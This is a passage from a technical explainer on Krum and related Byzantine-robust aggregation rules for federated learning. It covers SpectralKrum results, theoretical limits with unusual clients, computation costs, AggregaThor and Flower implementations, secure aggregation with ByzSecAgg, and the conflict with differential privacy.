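Cosine distance accounts for most of the gain on the smile data, where selecting layer by layer made Krum slightly worse. When the researchers shuffled the celebrities' photographs evenly among 200 clients, the original Krum reached 91.3%, compared with 72.4% without shuffling. Not all of that difference comes from which faces each client had, since the unshuffled version had 1,800 clients with far fewer photographs each.

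When attackers trained on randomly changed labels, the original Krum reached 72.3% accuracy on the smile task and the full method reached 88.7%, both almost the same as without attackers. The method helps with differing data in these tasks, but the results are weak evidence that it protects better against attacks, because this attack lowered the original Krum's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

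The paper also claims a better theoretical angle α for the layerwise version, but the guarantee does not improve. The claim rests on the √d in Krum's formula, since each layer has fewer parameters than the whole model. However, the formula also divides by the length of the true gradient, which is shorter for a single layer too. If layer j has mⱼ parameters and noise of standard deviation σ per coordinate, Krum's expected output for that layer lies within η·√mⱼ·σ of the layer's true gradient. The squares of these bounds add up to η²·dσ² over all layers, which is the squared bound for the whole vector. The guarantee also assumes that all honest updates come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to the celebrities or the writers.

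### Comparing updates along past directions

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of dimensions in another way in *SpectralKrum*. They assume that honest training moves the model mostly along a few directions, even if individual clients' updates differ, and that the server can learn these directions from earlier rounds.

1. Keep the last 50 combined updates and set aside the longest and shortest.
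2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to extract up to 50 directions from the rest.
3. Describe each new update by its coordinates along these directions, and use Krum's scores on the coordinates to select n − f − 2 updates.
4. Discard any selected update with too large a remainder outside these directions. The limit comes from the remainders of the stored updates.
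5. Average what is left, using the full vectors.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The server drew ten clients per round, and the results below are for two attackers. Each figure is the mean accuracy over all rounds, so slow early progress lowers it.

| Attack | Krum | Multi-Krum | SpectralKrum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 51.7% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
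| False labels | 27.3% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Sign reversal | 26.4% | 50.9% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Slow drift of the stored directions | 27.4% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
| Steering along the stored directions | 26.4% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 39.6% |

Krum's accuracy was about 27% with or without attackers, so the differences between clients' data caused the low accuracy here. Multi-Krum nearly doubled that figure by averaging several clients' updates in each round.

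SpectralKrum did much better than Krum, but its largest lead over Multi-Krum in any test was 0.05 percentage points, under the slow drift, and it took about 160 times as long per round. Tripathi and colleagues report no consistent advantage when malicious updates lie within the usual directions, as they do with false labels. SpectralKrum's low accuracy without attackers may come from the limit in step 4. The stored updates are averages over several clients, and an individual honest client's update can easily have a larger remainder than an average.

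Small differences in this table deserve little weight. SpectralKrum had a higher mean accuracy under five of the study's six attacks than with no attack, which is hard to explain unless the runs varied a good deal. The study used a single data set and a very small network, and its attackers did not adjust to the server's directions in real time.

### An unusual client or a careful attacker

Comparing the vectors cannot establish whether honest or Byzantine clients sent them, so no rule can have a κ* of zero. In the ten-client example with f = 3, the honest average is 0.3 if the three clients that send 1 are honest and 0 if they are Byzantine. The server's output is therefore wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases.

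More rounds do not necessarily help, because the attackers can compute x − 1 in every round, just as honest clients with unusual data would. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training method there are cases in which the expected squared gradient at the final model is at least of order δζ², however many gradients the workers compute. Here δ is the share of Byzantine workers and ζ² is the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean.

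They also point out that a large enough model may avoid this problem by fitting every client's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink to zero together, so a persistent attacker eventually stands out. Their theorem requires the average squared distance between clients' gradients and their mean to be at most B² times the squared length of the mean gradient, with B² below 1/(60cδ), where the constant c depends on the aggregation rule.

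Rare groups make this condition hard to meet. Suppose the model already fits 70% of the clients perfectly, and the remaining 30% all have the same non-zero gradient v. The mean gradient is 0.3v, and the average squared distance from it is 0.21‖v‖², so B² must be at least 0.21/0.09 ≈ 2.33. Even with c = 1, the theorem only covers cases with fewer than one attacker in 140 workers. For a group that makes up 10% of the clients, B² must be at least 9, and the limit is one in 540. Krum alone does not meet the theorem's requirements. It would keep choosing the zero gradients of the clients whose data the model already fits, and training would stop before the model had learned from the others.

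A server can do better if it has information beyond the updates themselves. Tripathi and colleagues describe FLTrust, in which the server computes its own gradient on a small set of clean examples and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. They consider this often impractical because the server may have no labelled data. The clean examples would also have to include the rare groups, or the server would again give too little weight to the clients that hold them.

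## AggregaThor and the cost of comparing every pair

A server running Krum needs no data of its own, but it has to compare every pair of updates, which takes more computation than averaging them. The server also needs access to individual updates, which conflicts with two common ways of protecting clients' privacy.

### Counting the operations

Among n updates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair, the server subtracts d coordinates, squares the differences and adds them up, which takes about 3d operations. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019), in *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, give 10⁹ parameters as the size of some modern models. With 100 workers and a model of that size, there are 4,950 pairs, and the distances take

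4,950 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³ operations.

Averaging the same updates takes about 10¹¹ operations. On a server that performs 10¹² operations per second, Krum would need 15 seconds per round, while averaging would need a tenth of a second.

The server must also sort each update's distances to find its nearest neighbours. For 100 updates, this takes roughly 66,000 comparisons in total, which is negligible. In their preprint, Blanchard and colleagues give the time for both steps together as O(n²(d + log n)), where the O means that constant factors are left out. Averaging takes O(nd) time.

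Krum's cost therefore doubles when the number of parameters doubles, and quadruples when the number of workers doubles. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui stress that the cost is linear in d, because most classic security mechanisms are at least quadratic in d, which would mean 10¹⁸ operations here. Averaging is also linear in d, but Krum takes about 1.5n times as many operations however large the model is. *AGGREGATHOR* is misleading when it describes Krum's cost as essentially that of averaging when d is much larger than n.

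Whether this slows training depends on how long the workers take. In a network that uses each parameter once per example, computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter and example. Computing the distances between 100 updates therefore takes as many operations as computing one worker's gradient on about 2,500 examples. If the server is as fast as a worker, workers that process 50 examples per round spend most of their time waiting for it, but the wait adds little to the round when each worker processes 100,000.

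Moving and storing the updates can be a bigger problem. At four bytes per number, each update in the example is 4 GB, and receiving 100 of them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 320 seconds, whichever rule the server uses to combine them. A server that averages can add each update to a running sum and then delete it, but Krum's server has to keep all 400 GB until it has chosen which updates to use.

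One-pass Multi-Krum takes little more computation than Krum, since the server only has to average the m selected updates as well. With m = 90, averaging takes 9 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 0.6% of the number needed to compute the distances. The repeated version takes only slightly more computation than the one-pass version if the server stores the distances from the first pass.

The server can also split the work across machines without changing the result. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so ten machines can each hold a tenth of the coordinates and compute partial sums for all 4,950 pairs. They then need to exchange only these sums.

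Approximate distances are riskier. If the server compares only a random 1% of the coordinates and scales up the result, the estimate works well for honest noise, which is spread over many coordinates. But an attacker who puts a huge value into a single coordinate would escape notice in 99% of rounds, and Krum would no longer limit the damage. Comparing fewer coordinates doesn't always save time either. SpectralKrum does this, and its rounds were still slow.

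### A robust version of TensorFlow

In 2019, a group at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne that included two of Krum's creators built AggregaThor, a system that added Multi-Krum to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Operators could choose the aggregation rule on the command line and add new rules as Python scripts.

A robust aggregation rule alone would not have protected TensorFlow. As *AGGREGATHOR* explains, TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could skip the aggregation and overwrite the model's parameters. In TensorFlow's own example of distributed training, workers wrote directly to the shared parameters. AggregaThor's developers changed TensorFlow so that the server refused computations sent by other machines and only the server could define what the workers computed.

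Malicious workers can also send values such as infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity). A single NaN in an average makes the result NaN. It can also disrupt Krum's sorting, because every comparison with NaN is false, so the value may end up anywhere in the list. AggregaThor's versions of Multi-Krum and Bulyan accept inputs containing such values.

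The server can safely handle updates that produce non-finite distances by treating those distances as infinite. Each honest update has n − f − 1 other honest updates to compare with, and its score uses only the nearest n − f − 2. So if at most f workers send such updates, every honest score stays finite and the server ranks the faulty updates last.

The same tolerance allowed the developers to use UDP, a network protocol that does not resend lost data. They ran 19 workers with f = 8 and used UDP for the gradients of up to eight of them. When they made the network drop 10% of packets, AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times as fast as TensorFlow with its usual reliable protocol. But each unreliable connection counts towards f, so a system with f = 8 and eight such connections cannot also tolerate attackers among the other workers.

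*AGGREGATHOR* also argues that Multi-Krum is sufficient against attackers with resources similar to the server's, because finding a harmful vector that Multi-Krum would still select supposedly requires solving an optimization problem. It estimates that this would take 10²⁰ operations per round with 100 workers, 10⁹ parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹. The attack in *A Little Is Enough*, from the same year, undermines this argument because it takes only a few operations per coordinate and worker.

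### The overhead of 19%

The developers measured AggregaThor's speed on 20 machines of the French research cluster Grid'5000. Each had two Intel Xeon processors, 128 GiB of memory and a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection. One machine was the server and the other 19 were honest workers. They trained a convolutional network with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 250 and f = 4.

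The 19% is the relative difference between the times two systems took to reach half of TensorFlow's final accuracy. The times in seconds are calculated from TensorFlow's time of 3 minutes and 9 seconds.

| System | Extra time | Time to half of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow with averaging | – | 189 s |
| AggregaThor with averaging | 7% | 202 s |
| AggregaThor with Multi-Krum | 19% | 225 s |
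| AggregaThor with Bulyan | 43% | 270 s |

Part of the overhead comes from the framework, since AggregaThor was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with averaging. Within AggregaThor, replacing averaging with Multi-Krum made training about 11% slower.

That slowdown could have two causes. The server takes longer to combine the updates in each round, and it may also need more rounds, because it averages only 13 of the 19 updates and so gets a noisier result. *AGGREGATHOR* attributes the slowdown entirely to computation, because the coordinate-wise median, which uses even less of the workers' information, needed no more rounds than TensorFlow at this batch size.

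A separate measurement of the time per round does not quite fit this explanation. Aggregation took 27% of each round with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. If the rest of the round took equally long for both, a round with Bulyan was about 52% longer than one with Multi-Krum. Yet Bulyan took only 20% longer to reach the target. Either Bulyan needed about a fifth fewer rounds, or the two measurements are not comparable.

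The test also favoured Multi-Krum, because noise does the least harm early in training and with large batches. With mini-batches of 20, Multi-Krum still reached the accuracy of averaging, but the median no longer did. The 19% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the computing overhead for this cluster and network, but it does not measure how many extra rounds noise would add later in training or on a harder task.

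With up to six workers, AggregaThor processed as many gradients per second as TensorFlow, but with more workers it fell behind. The gap was smaller for ResNet-50, a much larger image network, because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in an image, so the workers do more computation per parameter. The work of computing gradients and the work of comparing them both grow with d, so a larger model does not by itself reduce the relative overhead, although according to the paper it generally should.

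Draco, a rival system that has several workers compute the same gradients and compares the results, was at least ten times slower than all the TensorFlow-based systems. To tolerate four Byzantine workers, it needs nine times as many gradients.

### Software that offers Krum today

AggregaThor is now of historical interest. Its developers wrote it for TensorFlow 1.10.1, released in 2018, and Google replaced that version's programming interface a year later. Anyone who wants Krum today would more likely use a federated learning library.

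Flower offers both rules as ready-made strategies. The Multi-Krum strategy has two settings of its own, `num_malicious_nodes` for f and `num_nodes_to_select` for m. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*, Krum is Multi-Krum with `num_nodes_to_select` fixed at 1.

Both strategies also accept `weighted_by_key`, which names the value used to weight clients in an average. It has no effect on Krum, which returns a single update. The 2017 definition of Multi-Krum gives all selected updates equal weight. If an operator instead weights them by the number of examples each client reports, an attacker whose update is selected can increase its influence by overstating that number.

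Unlike Flower's Multi-Krum, its Bulyan strategy checks whether enough clients have replied for the chosen f. According to *Code source de flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan*, the server skips aggregation and logs a warning if it receives fewer than 4f + 3 valid replies. An operator who uses Multi-Krum has to add a similar check for 2f + 3 valid replies.

Other packages are mainly for research. Calicarpa's *Krum, the Library* is a framework for comparing robust rules under simulated attacks, released under the MIT licence. A smaller project, documented in *Aggregation Strategies*, follows the 2017 definition of the score, as Blades does, and requires users to set `num_of_malicious_clients`.

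All of these implementations of Krum leave the choice of f to the operator. Yang and Imam (2025) propose a variant called ArKrum for operators who don't know this number.

### Distances between updates the server cannot see

In federated learning, clients don't share their data, but their updates can still reveal a good deal about it. Secure aggregation is a set of cryptographic methods that let the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients want to send 0.9 and 1.2 and share the random number 57, one sends 57.9 and the other −55.8. The sum is still 2.1, but the distance between the two messages is 113.7 instead of 0.3, so Krum cannot work with them.

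One compromise is to divide the clients into random groups and reveal only each group's sum. The server could then apply Krum to the group averages, as it does with bucketing. But Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023) point out in *ByzSecAgg* that smaller groups protect privacy less and larger groups make it easier for an attacker to hide.

Their own scheme lets the server learn the exact distances between all updates without seeing the updates. It hides the updates in polynomials. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the updates of two clients differ by 3 in the first and by 4 in the second. The squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. Now write the differences as coefficients of one polynomial, and in reverse order as coefficients of another:

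(3 + 4x)(4 + 3x) = 12 + 25x + 12x².

The coefficient of x is the squared distance, and the server can find it without knowing 3 or 4. Three other clients each compute the product at a different x, for example 49 at x = 1, 110 at x = 2 and 195 at x = 3. Only one polynomial of degree two passes through these three points, so the server can calculate its coefficients.

The full scheme works as follows.

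1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers and cuts it into K pieces of equal length.
2. It publishes a short commitment to each piece, a cryptographic value that does not reveal the piece but prevents the client from changing it later.
3. It builds two polynomials with the pieces as coefficients, in opposite orders, and adds random terms. It then sends every other client the value of each polynomial at a different point.
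4. For every pair of updates, each client multiplies the differences between the values it has received, adds further random terms that leave the important coefficient unchanged, and sends the result to the server.
5. The server recovers the distances, runs Multi-Krum and announces which clients it has selected.
6. Each client adds up the values it holds for the selected clients, and the server reconstructs the sum of their updates.

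The random terms in step 3 prevent a limited number of colluding clients from reconstructing anyone's update. The terms in step 4 hide the other coefficients, such as the 12s in the example, from the server. The commitments let clients check that each sender used the same update in both polynomials. Without this check, an attacker could use two different vectors and make the server compute a false distance.

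Most of the cost falls on the clients. The table applies the formulas of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues to 100 clients and a model with a million parameters. The scheme must withstand ten Byzantine clients, ten colluding clients and ten that drop out, so K, the number of pieces, can be at most 25. BREA is an earlier scheme with the same purpose.

| Number of values | Krum without protection | BREA | ByzSecAgg |
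|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by each client | 1 million | 100 million | 8 million |
| Needed by the server | 100 million | 31 million | 2.6 million |
| Commitments | – | 1 billion | 11,300 |

ByzSecAgg has far lower overhead than BREA, but each client still sends eight times as much data as it would without protection, a serious burden for a phone with a slow connection. The server receives less than before because the clients now compare the updates. Each client compares all 4,950 pairs, using vectors one twenty-fifth of the original length. Together, the clients perform about four times as many multiplications as a server that sees the updates.

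The protection is incomplete because the server learns all the pairwise distances as well as the sum of the selected updates. In a one-parameter model, that would narrow every client's update to two possible values. In a large model, the distances reveal much less about any single update, though they still show which clients sent similar updates.

The choice of m also affects privacy. With m = 1, the sum of the selected updates is one client's update, and the server sees it in full. Secure aggregation therefore makes sense only with Multi-Krum, and protects clients better when m is large.

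### Noise added to protect privacy

Clients can also protect themselves by adding random noise to their updates. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much a result can depend on any one training example. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output from the first is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(output from the second is in S) + δ.

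With ε = 0.2 and a tiny δ, replacing one example makes any outcome at most about 1.22 times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and requires more noise.

This noise makes Krum's task harder, because honest updates move farther apart. If clients add independent noise with standard deviation τ to each coordinate, the expected squared noise in an update rises from dσ² to d(σ² + τ²). The 2017 condition becomes

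η(n, f)·√(d(σ² + τ²)) < ‖g‖.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives a formula for τ. Each client first shortens every example's gradient to a length of at most C. It then draws a mini-batch of b examples from a data set of N and adds noise with

τ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25b/(Nδ))) / ( b · ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)N/b) ).

The paper's experiments used 15 workers, a network with 79,510 parameters, C = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With ε = 0.2, the 60,000 MNIST digits and mini-batches of 50, the formula gives τ = 0.044. Over all coordinates, the noise has a typical length of √79,510 × 0.044 ≈ 12.3. The true gradient cannot be longer than 2, because no single example's gradient is.

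With three Byzantine workers, η is 7.8. The table shows how long the true gradient would have to be for the guarantee to apply, even if the mini-batches caused no noise. The last column uses the smaller factor of 3.03 that follows from the 2026 bound for the original Krum.

| Mini-batch | Length of the added noise | Gradient needed, 2017 factor | Gradient needed, 2026 factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.3 | 96 | 37 |
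| 1,500 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| 60,000 (all the data) | 0.46 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Every value in the 2017 column exceeds 2, so the original guarantee could not apply at any batch size. With the newer factor, the guarantee could apply only to very large batches, and only while the gradient is close to its maximum length.

Larger models make the problem worse, because the length of the noise grows with √d. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, conclude that the batch size must grow in proportion to √d or the share of Byzantine workers must shrink accordingly. By this rule, going from 79,510 parameters to a billion would require batches about 112 times as large. They call it impractical to combine differential privacy and Byzantine resilience in large models.

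The experiments in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* were more encouraging than the theory. They tested Krum and three other rules with three or six attackers among the 15 workers. On Fashion-MNIST, the network reached 84 to 85% accuracy without attacks or added noise. With the strongest privacy setting, ε = 0.05, and six attackers using the small shifts from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy stayed well below 60% under every rule, even with batches of 1,500. With ε = 0.2 and three attackers, larger batches improved accuracy considerably. But in the harder settings, workers needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with about 50.

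Training could succeed where the condition fails partly because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the attacks tested were not the worst possible. The workers also used momentum with β = 0.99, which averages out much of the added noise. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the noise is added to the gradients before the worker averages them.

The privacy in these tests was weaker than the values of ε suggest, because each value applies to a single step. Guerraoui and colleagues note that under the classical rule the values add up over the steps. For 300 steps with ε = 0.2, the total is 60, which guarantees practically no privacy. More refined accounting methods give smaller totals.

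If clients trusted the server with their updates, it could run Krum on the exact updates and add the noise afterward, which would keep the distances accurate. Guerraoui and colleagues consider such trust unrealistic. Krum would also then need much more noise than averaging. Replacing one example changes the average of 15 updates, each computed from a mini-batch of 50, by at most 2C/750. With Krum, the same replacement can cause a different client's update to be selected, and that update may differ from the first by as much as 2C.
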